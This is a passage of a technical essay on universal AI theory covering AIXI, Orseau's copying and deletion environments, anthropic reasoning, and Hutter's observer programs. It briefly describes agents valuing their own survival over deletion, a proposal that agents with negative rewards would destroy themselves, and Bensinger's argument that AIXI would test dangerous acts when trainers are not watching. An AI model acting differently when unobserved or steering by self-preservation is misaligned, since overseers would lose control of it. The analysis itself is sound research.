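Each copy thus acts like extra discounting. The surviving line's rewards shrink by a factor of $\gamma/2$ per step instead of $\gamma$, so always copying is never worth more than $R$, as Orseau points out. The value of staying grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so more patient agents demand a larger reward for teleporting. If rewards can't exceed 1, a copy-centred agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ that earns even 0.01 per step by staying will never agree to this kind of teleportation.

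### The zero point of the reward scale

"Eleven times as much" is meaningful only if a reward of zero has a fixed meaning. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of every policy by the same amount and changes no decision. Here the subtraction can change the decision, because the policies differ in how much existence they contain. Counting copies by weight and discounting as usual, never copying amounts to 10 steps of existence at $\gamma = 0.9$, and always copying to only about 1.8. The formula gives a deleted agent zero, so the result depends on how far above zero the rewards for existing are.

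The following calculation, which is not in Orseau's paper, subtracts $R'$ from every reward that an agent receives while it exists and leaves deletion at zero. Staying now pays 0, the doomed copy gets $-R'$, and the surviving copy gets $R - R'$. Never copying is worth 0. For always copying,

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(-R') + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R - R' + \gamma W), \qquad \text{so} \qquad W = \frac{R - 2R'}{2-\gamma}$$

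This is positive if $R$ is more than $2R'$, whatever the discount factor. With $R' = 1$, $R = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the subtraction reverses the agent's decision:

| Rewards | Staying | Doomed copy | Surviving copy | Never copying | Always copying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 7.27 | Refuses |
| After subtracting 1 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 0 | 5.45 | Copies |

So 9 of the 11 come from treating deletion as the loss of a future worth $R'$ per step. The remaining 2 are needed to offset a copy that receives no reward for one step.

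Neither scale is correct in general. Subtracting $R'$ makes an ordinary step of staying put worth the same as not existing, which may not be what a designer wants. But a designer who chooses a scale from 0 to 1 for convenience also sets how bad deletion is for the agent, perhaps without noticing.

The slot-centred agents' refusals depend on the same convention. Subtracting slightly more than $R'$ from every reward in the cut-and-paste environment gives staying a negative value, while an empty slot is still worth zero. The dynamic agent that turned down a million would then leave at the first opportunity, whatever the reward for moving. The copy-centred agent's choice would not change, because exactly one agent exists at every step whether it stays or moves.

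### Whether a doomed copy should count for half

An agent that expects to become one of the two copies faces an even chance of imminent deletion, so it should require a large reward to agree. Requiring so much is much harder to justify if the agent cares about both copies. Copying replaces one agent whose future is worth 10 with one whose future is worth $R + 9$ and another that exists for a single step and gets nothing.

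Other ways of weighing the two copies give very different prices:

| Weighing of the copies | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | $11R'$ | $101R'$ |
| In proportion to how long each line will last, discounted | $2R'$ | $2R'$ |
| Adding up all the rewards | $R'$ | $R'$ |

In the middle row, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the doomed copy lasts 1 step and the surviving line lasts 10 discounted steps, so their weights are 1/11 and 10/11. With $R' = 1$, copying beats staying when $\tfrac{10}{11}(R + 9) > 10$, that is, when $R > 2$.

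Adding up rewards is harmless here because there are never more than two agents, but the totals become infinite again when populations grow very quickly. Weighting copies by how long they last makes a bad branch count for less the sooner it ends. This looks like wishful thinking to an agent that wonders which copy it will be, because a copy's early deletion is no reason to think one is less likely to be that copy.

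*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* gives each possible mental state $b$ a weight of roughly $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from the agent's present state $a$. The agent's value is the weighted sum of these states' utilities. A doomed copy's brief existence would add a term to this sum without halving the survivor's terms, because the formula doesn't divide weight among copies. But the paper derives the weights only up to a constant factor, so they don't give a threshold to compare with $11R'$.

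Equal weights also make the price depend on timing in an odd way. Suppose the original goes on earning $R'$ for $d$ steps before the environment deletes it. The same reasoning as for a single copy gives a threshold of

$$R'\left(1 + \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

| What happens to the original | Threshold at $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Disappears in the same step (cut-and-paste) | $R'$ |
| Gets 0 once, then deletion | $11R'$ |
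| Earns $R'$ for 1 step, then deletion | $10R'$ |
| Earns $R'$ for 10 steps, then deletion | $4.5R'$ |
| Earns $R'$ for 50 steps, then deletion | $1.05R'$ |

The decline down the table makes sense, since an original that lives longer loses less. The jump at the top is harder to accept. If the original disappears in the same step, the formula doesn't count it as a copy or its disappearance as a death. If it lasts one step longer, it gets half the weight, even if that step is a millisecond and the original has no time to notice anything.

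### Scanning a person and destroying the original later

Many people have a similar reaction to the human version of the two experiments. In Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, a traveller who regularly goes to Mars by teletransporter presses the button one day and finds himself still on Earth. A new scanner has recorded him without destroying him, but it has damaged his heart, and he will die within a few days. His healthy replica on Mars has forty years ahead of him and promises to look after the traveller's family and finish his book. Parfit calls the ordinary trip Simple Teletransportation and the failed one the Branch-Line Case.

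Without discounting, weighting the two bodies equally gives an average of about twenty years of life. Counting only the replica gives forty years, and counting only the body on Earth gives a few days.

Philosophers disagree even about the ordinary trip. Carroll (2009), in *Who Are You?*, reports a poll of 931 philosophers on whether a teletransporter that uses new matter means survival or death. Of these, 36.1% chose survival, 31.1% chose death, and 32.6% gave some other answer. The question included no further detail, so the results don't show how many would have changed their minds if the original had remained.

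The Branch-Line Case makes the procedure look worse. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, expects most people to see the prospect as nearly as bad as ordinary death. The blogger Dynomight, in a post named after Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons*, shortens the delay to a few minutes, notes that the final effect is the same as in a normal trip, and asks whether the reader would still be upset.

A copy-centred agent can reproduce this mixed reaction. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with $R = 5R'$, it accepts cut-and-paste and refuses a copy with delayed deletion, though probably not for the reason a person would. The agent treats the two copies as equally good candidates for its future, whereas a person who dreads the new scanner is more likely to think that he will certainly be the one left on Earth. A slot-centred agent reasons as that person does, but it would have refused the ordinary trip as well.

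Parfit rejects the mixed reaction. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, with or without an overlap, because the replica is psychologically continuous with the traveller. In the 1987 reply, he admits that he would find this hard to believe if it happened to him. He also says that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that the traveller on Earth surely has more reason to worry than if the replica were about to die instead. They add that causes can matter as well as effects. For example, it can matter whether someone says a kind thing out of love or only to spare your feelings.

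Parfit discusses a requirement from the philosopher Bernard Williams that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between the two of us, and not on what happens to other people. Suppose the scanner's signal also reaches Io, a moon of Jupiter. It would be strange if the traveller's survival on Mars depended on whether scientists on Io built a second replica. Yet the copy-centred agent would halve the weight of the Mars replica as soon as it learned that they planned to build one. The agent can be defended on the grounds that Williams's requirement is about identity, whereas a probability can depend on what else is possible. A lottery ticket's chance of winning falls when the organisers sell more tickets, although nothing about the ticket has changed.

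The question also arises at different times. The copy-centred agent decides how much reward it would need to agree before the copying, when both copies are still in its future, whereas the traveller in the Branch-Line Case already knows which body he has. A copy-centred agent in his position remembers taking action 1 and seeing 0, so it knows that the environment is about to delete it. It has no future copies, so every action is worth zero to it. The survivor in the next slot shares all but one observation of its history, but adds no value because the formula includes only an agent's descendants.

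So the agent that was supposed to identify with the content of its memory ends up closer to the frightened traveller than to Parfit. Under the rule on Orseau's list that counts every agent with a shared ancestor, the doomed copy would care about the survivor. It still couldn't help it, since the environment doesn't let one copy's actions affect another.

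## What a learning agent can discover about being copied or deleted

AIMU knows the environment's rules from the start, so a copy that is about to be deleted knows it will be. AIXI has to infer the rules from its interaction history, which is misleading in the delayed-deletion environment because no agent that survives has a deletion in its history.

### What the survivors remember

Suppose an agent copies itself, stays put for one step, and then copies itself twice more. Four agents end up with different memories of the rewards:

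| Agent | Step 1: copy | Step 2: stay | Step 3: copy | Step 4: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left behind at step 1 | 0 | (deleted) | – | – |
| Left behind at step 3 | $R$ | $R'$ | 0 | (deleted) |
| Left behind at step 4 | $R$ | $R'$ | $R$ | 0 |
| Survivor | $R$ | $R'$ | $R$ | $R$ |

The survivor remembers receiving $R$ every time it copied and $R'$ every time it stayed. Every earlier agent's memory showed the same pattern when it decided whether to copy. The agents left behind received 0 instead of $R$, a sign that something was wrong, but only after they had decided, and the environment deleted each of them before any later agent could inherit the memory.

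The survivor would have exactly the same memory if it had received the same two rewards in the ordinary one-place world described earlier. Orseau uses this fact to predict what AIXI will do. In his Proposition 3 (in the volume edited by Goertzel and colleagues), he considers the cut-and-paste environment with rewards between 0 and 1. He states that if one action gives a higher reward than the other by a fixed margin, however small, then there is a history after which AIXI prefers that action.

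The proof divides the environments that fit AIXI's memory into two sets. One contains the environments that no future actions could ever distinguish from the one-place world, with total weight $w_{\text{same}}$. The other contains those that some sequence of actions would expose as different, with total weight $w_{\text{diff}}$. In the indistinguishable environments, action 1 is better by exactly $R - R'$, because the future looks the same after either action. In the distinguishable ones anything might happen, but no future can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. AIXI therefore prefers action 1 if

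$$R - R' > \frac{w_{\text{diff}}}{w_{\text{same}}}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a difference of 0.01 between the rewards, $w_{\text{diff}}$ must be less than a thousandth of $w_{\text{same}}$. A long enough history can make it this small by ruling out the distinguishable environments one at a time, starting with the one with the most weight. Each would respond differently from the real environment to some sequence of actions, so once the agent has taken those actions, that environment is inconsistent with its memory.

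Proposition 6 extends the result to a copy with delayed deletion. It needs almost no further proof, because any agent that still has a choice about copying has a history that cut-and-paste would also have produced. AIXI therefore copies itself for a slightly larger reward, such as 0.2 for copying against 0.1 for staying. In the same case, the copy-centred AIMU with $\gamma = 0.9$ would copy only for a reward above 1.1, which is more than the maximum possible reward.

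Orseau describes AIXI as optimistic and attributes this to "a kind of 'anthropic effect'", because any agent that is about to copy itself has survived all the earlier copies and remembers no wrong forecasts. AIXI therefore never expects to be the copy that the environment deletes. But after it has copied itself ten times, twenty agents have received an observation immediately after a copy, and ten of them saw 0 when AIXI had predicted $R$, so half of the forecasts were wrong.

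Both propositions guarantee only that a suitable history exists. AIXI might never produce it, for instance if its prior makes action 1 look so disastrous that AIXI never tries it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* suggests adding an exploration component to AIXI, or making it optimistic about untried actions. More exploration would help AIXI learn that copying yields reward $R$, but not what happens to the copies that don't survive, because each experiment would only add another $R$ to the survivor's memory.

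### Giving the agent hypotheses about copying

An agent that considers worlds with several agents may be about as optimistic as ordinary AIXI, which considers only worlds with one. Orseau also defines learning versions of his copy-centred and slot-centred agents, which apply the Solomonoff prior to all computable multi-slot environments. He expects, but doesn't prove, that these agents behave much like AIXI, since no observation they receive reveals that a copy exists.

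His formulas show why the agent learns so little from experience. A deterministic copying environment that produces an agent with the survivor's memory fits that memory perfectly, and so does the one-place world. If the copying environment starts with a hundredth of the one-place world's weight, the ratio is the same after a million copies. The agent's prior therefore determines how seriously it takes the possibility of being copied, even after it has survived many times.

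The agent could instead treat each copy as a coin toss that decides which copy it becomes. Every $R$ after a copy would then halve the relative weight of the copying environment, and ten survivals would reduce it by a factor of 1,024, so the agent would grow more confident that copying doesn't happen. These are the same two ways of dividing probability that separated the thirder from the halfer. Neither makes a surviving agent more likely to believe that it left copies behind.

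Orseau's solution in Proposition 7 is to have the learning copy-centred agent consider only environments that follow the rule for copying with delayed deletion. The agent knows the rewards, but it doesn't know which slot it will occupy after staying, or which slots the doomed copy and the new copy will occupy. Any computable rule could determine these slots, as long as the two copies go to different ones.

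Under this restriction, the learning agent behaves like the copy-centred AIMU, with the same threshold of $11R'$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. Slot numbers don't affect the copy-centred value, so each policy has the same value in every environment under consideration. A weighted sum over these environments therefore ranks the policies in the same order as any one environment does. But the agent has not learned anything, because its designer told it that copying happens, and the only thing left for it to discover doesn't affect its decision.

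### An agent that keeps its habits

Proposition 8 places the learning version of the static slot-centred agent in the same set of copying environments, with $R$ and $R'$ equal and positive, so the rewards give no reason to prefer either action. From the first step, the agent is forced to follow a fixed computable policy, such as always copying or never copying. Orseau proves that if this goes on long enough, the agent will never depart from that policy after it regains control.

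Because this agent assumes that it has never left its assigned slot, say slot 1, environments that would have moved it by now add nothing to its values. Of the environments that do contribute, *lasting* ones will keep the agent in slot 1 for as long as it follows its habit, while *temporary* ones have kept it there so far but will eventually move it even if it follows the habit. Over time, each temporary environment drops out of the calculation when it reaches the point where it would have moved the agent, while all the lasting ones remain.

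One lasting environment keeps the agent in slot 1 while it follows the habit, and sends it to slot 2 as soon as it does anything else. Let $w$ be the total weight of the lasting environments, $w_2$ the weight of this particular one, and $\varepsilon$ the weight of the remaining temporary ones. Then

$$V(\text{keep the habit}) \ge w\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V(\text{break it}) < (w - w_2 + \varepsilon)\,\frac{R}{1-\gamma}$$

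Once $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $w_2$, keeping the habit is worth more than departing from it. This holds for any computable habit, because for each one there is an environment that punishes departures from it. The program for that environment has to include the habit, so a complicated habit makes $w_2$ smaller and may take longer to become fixed.

If an agent has always copied itself, the survivor in the real environment left slot 1 at the first step. If the agent knew this, it would consider every action worthless. Instead, it keeps copying itself to avoid losing a place it left long ago. The static AIMU, which knows the rules, would never have copied itself. Exploration can't correct the learning agent's error, because if the agent stopped copying itself and left slot 1 as a result, it would next observe the same reward as before.

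Orseau describes the agent as acting out of habit and "fear" of the unknown. This fairly describes the mathematics, but the result depends on the two rewards being equal, so it doesn't show that the agent would turn down a much better reward to keep its habit.

### Death as missing probability

An agent can also stop existing without being copied first. The earlier fix for deletion let the probabilities of the next observation sum to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) points out that AIXI's standard mathematics already allows this. The paper's version of AIXI averages over semimeasures, which are distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one. AIXI needs semimeasures because some programs stop producing output, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

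Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death. After history $h_{\prec t}$ and action $a$, the probability of dying in environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(h_{\prec t}a) := 1 - \sum_o \nu(o \mid h_{\prec t}a)$$

If no observation arrives, the agent has no history from which to choose its next action, so the interaction ends. For example, if the only possible observations are red, with probability 0.6, and blue, with probability 0.3, the probability of death is 0.1.

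Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death were a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. Adding this state doesn't change the value of any policy, since all the terms it adds are zero. The same convention made the agent's valuation of teleportation depend on the reward scale. They also prove that, as a consequence, an AIMU with an action that causes certain, immediate death avoids that action if rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero, but takes it if all rewards are negative.

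Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it was capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a hard design problem. A designer can avoid the issue by adding an explicit death state and choosing its reward, so that whether the agent seeks death no longer depends on where zero falls on the reward scale.

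### How survival changes the estimate of risk

For every environment that could kill the agent, there is a safe one that gives observations the same relative probabilities, rescaled to add up to one so that death never happens. Each time a learning agent survives a risk, its belief shifts towards the safe environment. The only evidence that would favour the risky environment is the agent's death, after which it can't update its beliefs.

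Suppose that an agent starts with equal belief in a world with a 10% risk of death at every step and in that world's safe twin. Bayes' rule then gives the following figures:

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky world | Estimated risk at the next step | Chance of surviving this long in the risky world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
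| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

If the world is risky, the true figure in the third column is 10% in every row. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that AIXI's estimated risk of death approaches zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, even if the real risk never falls. The proof uses the Solomonoff prior and assumes that the true environment is computable.

This can change what the agent does. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one gives 1.5 but has a 10% chance of killing the agent each time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the safe action is worth 10 and always taking the risky one is worth about 7.1, so AIMU chooses the safe action. An AIXI that has taken the risky action many times and survived will value always taking it at almost 15.

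The surviving agent's conclusion is still reasonable, however. If 1,000 agents start in risky worlds and 1,000 in safe ones, about 5 of the first group and all of the second are still running after 50 steps. A survivor that considers itself safe is therefore very likely to be right. The exceptions are the few survivors in risky worlds, who have the most misleading evidence. Survival is evidence here because an agent in a risky world could easily have died, whereas in the copying environment some agent was certain to survive, so the survivor can't learn anything from the fact that it exists.

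Surviving also makes AIXI more confident only about the risks it takes. In one of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its memory is equally consistent with the real world and with an otherwise identical world where jumping is harmless. Its belief that the cliff is dangerous therefore doesn't change, even though it can become sure that it will go on living.

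### Whether AIXI would destroy itself

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) argues that AIXI can't properly learn that it is destructible. His standard example is a robot that drops an anvil on its own head. The post is a dialogue in which he presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own against a fictional defender of AIXI.

His main objection is that AIXI treats the world as a program that sends it observations, and its own calculations as happening outside that program. Suppose its designers attach a scanner that reads the state of its transistors. AIXI will learn to predict the scanner's readings, and may discover that its hardware is closely correlated with its choices. But its equation still assumes that it will choose every future action by calculating from an intact memory. So AIXI may expect damage to its hardware to change what it observes, but it will still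 expect to go on observing.

The defender proposes training AIXI with punishments that increase as it approaches a cliff. Bensinger has three replies:

- AIXI would learn to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, and would miss any danger that they hadn't noticed.
- It might suspect that there was a huge reward at the bottom of the cliff, and jump to find out.
- It would notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and would test the edge when nobody was there.

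The defender then suggests adding programs that halt, so that AIXI can represent its own end. Bensinger replies that a program that produces AIXI's past observations and then halts needs an extra rule, which makes it longer than a program that continues. The defender points out that a sequence like 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 leads naturally to 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger answers that an agent's experiences on its way to a cliff won't look anything like that, and that the bad periods in its past have always ended.

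Martin and colleagues answered part of this two years later: AIXI doesn't need extra hypotheses about its own death, because semimeasures already include them. But their theorem on survival supports Bensinger's other point, because experience pushes a surviving agent towards expecting to continue.

Death can affect a decision even if the agent considers it unlikely, so the length of the halting program also matters less than it seems to. Take an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that earns 0.9 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. Its future is worth 9 and could be worth at most 10. It could lose 9 from an anvil and gain at most 1, so it will leave the anvil alone unless it considers paradise at least nine times as likely as death. An agent that earns only 0.1 per step has 1 to lose and up to 9 to gain. AIXI might well avoid the anvil when life is good and try it when life is bad, without understanding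 in either case what the anvil would do to its computer.

Bensinger thinks it's reasonable to expect better, because humans don't drop anvils on their heads. A commenter on the post replies that his children would have made that kind of mistake long ago if their parents hadn't watched them. This is a point in favour of training, though children also feel pain and can learn from what happens to other people.

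*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tries to prove formally that AIXI fails when it is part of its own world, mainly for a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its observations. Introducing the paper, Wyeth (2025) reports that he could not find an existing solid formal proof of this failure, and he describes the paper's results as a mixture of positive and negative.

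Wyeth has also proposed a way for AIXI to learn about damage, which relies on a gap in AIXI's definition. Maximising expected reward determines what AIXI does when its history contains only actions it would have chosen, but not when it contains other actions. The usual extension accepts the recorded actions. At each step, Wyeth's "off-policy" version recalculates the actions it would have chosen, given the observations it received, and uses those instead of the recorded ones.

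Suppose AIXI chooses to raise its left arm, but engineers are holding a magnet near one of its circuits and the right arm goes up. Under the usual extension, the history records "right" and the camera shows the right arm, so there is nothing to explain. The off-policy agent works out that it would have chosen "left", so it has to explain why "left" was followed by a view of the right arm. The best explanation involves the magnet. Orseau and Ring's check for false memories works in a similar way.

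Wyeth proves that if such interference follows a computable rule, the off-policy agent handles it as well as ordinary AIXI would handle an environment that openly changed its actions by the same rule. He then argues less formally that small, harmless interventions would teach the agent how physical events affect its actions. The agent could then infer that an anvil would permanently disrupt its actions, and perhaps end all future reward, so it would avoid the experiment.

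This proposal is a good answer to the claim that AIXI could never learn to protect its hardware, but it works only if engineers carry out the harmless interventions first and the agent can observe what its body does. A real machine could only approximate AIXI, so it might mistake its own earlier errors for interference. The proposal also doesn't help with copying, because nothing alters the survivor's actions when the environment copies it, so recalculating them reveals no discrepancy.

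### Evidence that would reveal copying

If the observations included slot numbers, this would correct the static agent's mistake in Proposition 8, because after the first copy the survivor would observe "slot 2" and could no longer believe that it had stayed in slot 1. Slot numbers would help the copy-centred agent much less. The survivor would see its slot number go up by one each time it chose action 1, but cut-and-paste would produce the same numbers, so it would learn that it moves without learning that it leaves a copy behind.

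It would be more useful to report the copy set, for example by telling the agent that the environment has just copied it into slots 3 and 4 and will delete the copy in slot 3. This message doesn't violate Orseau's ban on interaction between copies, because it depends only on the agent's own history and on slot numbers. However, a world with a single agent could display the same messages, and its program might be shorter because it wouldn't have to keep track of other copies. The message is convincing only to an agent whose prior already gives enough weight to worlds in which such messages are true. Proposition 7 guarantees this by excluding all other worlds.

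An agent could also watch what happens to its copies. This requires interaction, so Orseau's proofs don't cover it. Commenters on Bensinger's post discuss a case in which several machines run AIXItl, a computable form of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time. Each machine can see itself in a mirror and read the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil falls on one machine, the rest read garbage from it. One commenter thinks the machines might conclude that the same process computes them all, and avoid anvils. Another replies that destroying one machine doesn't interrupt the others' input, so for them it is just one more observation. A complete model of AIXItl is also too large to be among AIXItl's own hypotheses.

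The second commenter is right that watching a twin's destruction doesn't show what it would be like to be the twin. Humans who see others die also infer that they themselves are the same kind of thing. Bensinger objects that AIXI can't represent this inference. A rough model of the other machines might still be enough for an agent, as rough models of each other are for people, but the agent would need a reason to apply the model to itself.

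Another commenter gives the example of a single AIXI that runs on several machines in different cities, with all the machines sharing their data. When someone destroys one machine, the agent stops receiving observations from that city and can no longer act there. It can learn from ordinary experience that each loss leaves it with less to see and do, and usually with less reward. As the number of machines falls from five to four to three, its history begins to resemble the sequence 12, 10, 8, which Bensinger considered unrealistic for an agent on its way to a cliff. The agent can extrapolate to zero machines without having experienced it. This works because the same agent survives each loss and remembers it, which the delayed-deletion environment prevents.

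Commenters on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, the previous post in Bensinger's series, suggest an agent that doesn't need such evidence. It would follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall rule for turning inputs into outputs. It would have preferences about the world rather than a reward signal to maximise, and it would search each possible world for everything that depends on its output. The agent would then treat a copy as one more thing its decision controls, and an anvil as something that reduces its control. Sceptical commenters reply that this leaves the hardest steps unexplained, including which possible worlds to consider and how the agent would recognise a computation equivalent to its own inside them.

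## Induction when a hypothesis must also say where the agent is

An agent that compares possible worlds has to work out what it would observe in each. AIXI can skip this step, because each of its hypotheses is a program that outputs AIXI's own observations. A program that generates a whole world with many agents in it produces everyone's observations together. Before the agent can test such a program against its memory, it needs to know which of those observations are its own.

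Suppose a hypothesis describes a world of a thousand slots and specifies the colour on every slot's screen at every step. If 400 of the screens will be red at the next step, the agent still can't derive from the hypothesis whether it will see red. The hypothesis is also hard to disprove, because the agent can reject it only if no slot has shown the sequence of colours the agent remembers, and this becomes less likely as the number of slots grows.

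### A world that contains every string

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, finds the same difficulty in physics. Astronomers first put the Earth at the centre of the universe, then made it one of several planets around the Sun, and later made the Sun one star among billions. Some physicists now propose many universes with different properties. After the early steps, people could no longer explain why they were on this planet and not another, but predictions improved so much that this hardly mattered. Hutter argues that if theorists keep enlarging the world their theories describe, predictions eventually get worse, and in the extreme case the theory predicts nothing.

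His extreme case is a world that consists of the binary numbers, written one after another:

$$1\;10\;11\;100\;101\;110\;111\;1000\;\ldots$$

A few lines of code can print a string that contains every finite sequence of zeros and ones. If our universe has a finite history, someone could in principle record it as a very detailed film and store the film as bits, and the string would contain those bits too. The short program would therefore be a perfect description of our universe, although Hutter calls it a theory of nothing.

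Suppose an agent has observed the bits 1011, which is 11 in binary, so its data are at the eleventh place in the list. The numbers 22 (10110) and 23 (10111) also begin with 1011, so the string contains the agent's data followed by a 0 in one place and by a 1 in another. Counting how often each bit follows doesn't help, because all sequences of the same length are equally frequent in the long run. The agent would have to know where in the string it is, but the place of its data in the list is just the data read as a number.

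For $n$ bits of data, the address is therefore about $n$ bits long. No other system of addresses can do much better for most data. There are $2^n$ sequences of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-9}$ addresses that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in 500 can have such an address. Some data do have short addresses. For example, a short program can calculate where to find a million zeros in a row. But that program relies on the regularity in the data, so it is an ordinary theory of the data with an unnecessary world added.

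### Counting the length of the address

Hutter's solution is to split every theory into two programs and count the length of both. The world program $q$ generates the whole world. The observer program $s$ reads that world and extracts the observations of one observer, so it has to specify where the observer is and what it can perceive. Of all the pairs that reproduce the observer's data so far, the best is the one with the smallest

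$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

The observer then makes predictions by running this pair further. Three of Hutter's examples show how the two lengths trade off:

| What the world program does | Its length | What the observer program has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Prints every binary number | Very short | The data themselves |
| Runs every possible program | Short | The program for our universe, and the observer's place in it |
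| Simulates gravity and the standard model of particle physics | Up to about 20,000 bytes | The observer's place in our universe |

The program in the second row runs all programs side by side, a little at a time, and interleaves their outputs. If our universe is computable, it is one of these outputs. But to pick it out, we must specify the program that generates it, so the total length is that of an ordinary theory plus a constant. The hypothesis that all computable universes exist is therefore nearly as good as the right theory of ours, but it doesn't help us find that theory.

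In the third row, specifying the observer's place takes very few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 bits pick out one person from seven billion. The total of 111 bits is about 14 bytes, far less than the 20,000 bytes he allows for the physics. A theory that describes a large universe can therefore be good even though it puts its observers in an unremarkable place. These figures cover only position. $s$ must also include the code that converts the state of a galaxy into the pixels of one camera, and Hutter doesn't estimate the length of that code.

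Copernicus's Sun-centred model has a simpler $q$ than an Earth-centred model, but it needs a more complicated $s$ to convert the planets' orbits into positions in the sky as seen from a moving Earth. If both models fit the data equally well, the Sun-centred one is better only if it reduces the complexity of $q$ by more than it increases the complexity of $s$.

If a theory is probabilistic, Hutter adds the $-\log_2 P(o)$ bits needed to record that the data were $o$. The theory that a fair coin produced $n$ bits of data therefore needs $n$ bits plus a short program. The theory that the world contains all strings needs about the same number, so it does no better than the coin theory. The binary digits of $\pi$ look random, but a program of fixed length computes them all. The coin theory may need fewer bits than this program for the first 28 digits, but it certainly needs more for the first million.

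Hutter also tries to justify preferring short programs. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that we are equally likely to be in the output of any program up to some very large length $L$. Adding unused bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does, so a program of $l$ bits has about $2^{L-l}$ padded versions. Each universe therefore appears roughly in proportion to its weight in the Solomonoff prior. To keep the proof simple, Hutter considers only observers who see their entire universe, so $s$ does nothing. The proof therefore supports counting the length of $q$. Counting the length of $s$ in the same way is a natural extension, but it also requires assuming that an observer's place within a universe is random.

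### Orseau's universal environment

Orseau constructs a similar world for agents that can act, in the volume edited by Goertzel and colleagues. This is the environment mentioned earlier that doubles the number of agents at every step. At step $t$ it copies the agent in slot $i$ into slots $i$ and $2^{t-1}+i$. The agent that stays in slot $i$ observes 0, and the one in the new slot observes 1. After three steps, the eight agents have the following memories:

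| Slot | Observations | Slot | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 7 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 1, 1, 1 |

Orseau's theorem is that for any deterministic environment $q$ with one agent and observations 0 and 1, exactly one of the $2^t$ slots contains an agent whose history after $t$ steps is what $q$ would have produced. The proof is by induction. At the start there is one agent with an empty history, which fits every environment. Suppose that after $t$ steps exactly one agent has a history that fits $q$. That agent takes an action, and $q$ would respond with either 0 or 1. The universal environment sends 0 to one copy of the agent and 1 to the other, so exactly one of the two still fits $q$. The descendants of all the other agents can't fit $q$, because their histories already contradict it.

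If the environment has run for long enough, at least one slot therefore contains an agent with the memory of someone playing chess against a competent opponent that follows a computable rule. There is no actual opponent, and the agent's moves don't affect what its copies observe. At the next step, one of its copies will probably see something that makes no sense as a reply.

No agent can find evidence against the universal environment, since every possible history occurs in it. Orseau concludes that its probability of being the true environment never changes, which he thinks raises questions about what anyone can know about the world. The hypothesis of a fair coin loses half its weight relative to the universal environment at every step. The universal environment still doesn't affect what a learning agent does, because its observations are the same for all actions and so it adds the same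 amount to the value of each.

A small change to the environment makes its constant weight harmful. The following example is not Orseau's. Suppose an observation of 1 is a reward, and the environment makes three copies of every agent at every step. After action 1, two of the copies see 1 and the third sees 0; after action 0, two see 0 and the third sees 1. Every history still occurs, but a copy-centred agent that believes in this environment prefers action 1. Now suppose the agent is in a random world with no copying, where action 0 brings a reward 90% of the time and action 1 only 10%. If the agent keeps choosing action 0, the true hypothesis loses about 0.47 bits of weight per step, because it gives each actual outcome a probability below 1. If the agent treats a copying hypothesis as a perfect fit whenever some slot contains its history, the false hypothesis loses no weight. After 100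 steps the true hypothesis has lost about 47 bits, and eventually the agent will switch to the worse action.

Hutter's rule prevents this by counting the bits needed to specify the slot number as part of the hypothesis's length. In Orseau's original environment, subtracting one from the slot number and writing the result in binary gives the agent's observations in reverse order. For example, slot 7 gives 110, and its agent saw 0, 1, 1. The slot number therefore encodes all of the agent's observations, just as a position in the string of all binary numbers encodes the data found there. Specifying the slot number takes $t$ bits after $t$ steps, so the universal environment loses weight exactly as fast as the hypothesis that the observations are fair coin flips.

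### An agent that is copied once

The earlier example of the red and blue screens, where only the copy that sees red gets a reward, is a simple test of these theories.

Hutter doesn't discuss copying, and he assumes that an observer's experience is a single growing sequence of bits, so his observer program has to follow one copy. "Read slot 1 at every step" and "read slot 1 until the copy, then slot 2" both fit the agent's memory, but the first is probably shorter. If the agent chooses the shortest pair, it should be certain that it will see red. One copy will see blue, even though its theory of the world was entirely correct.

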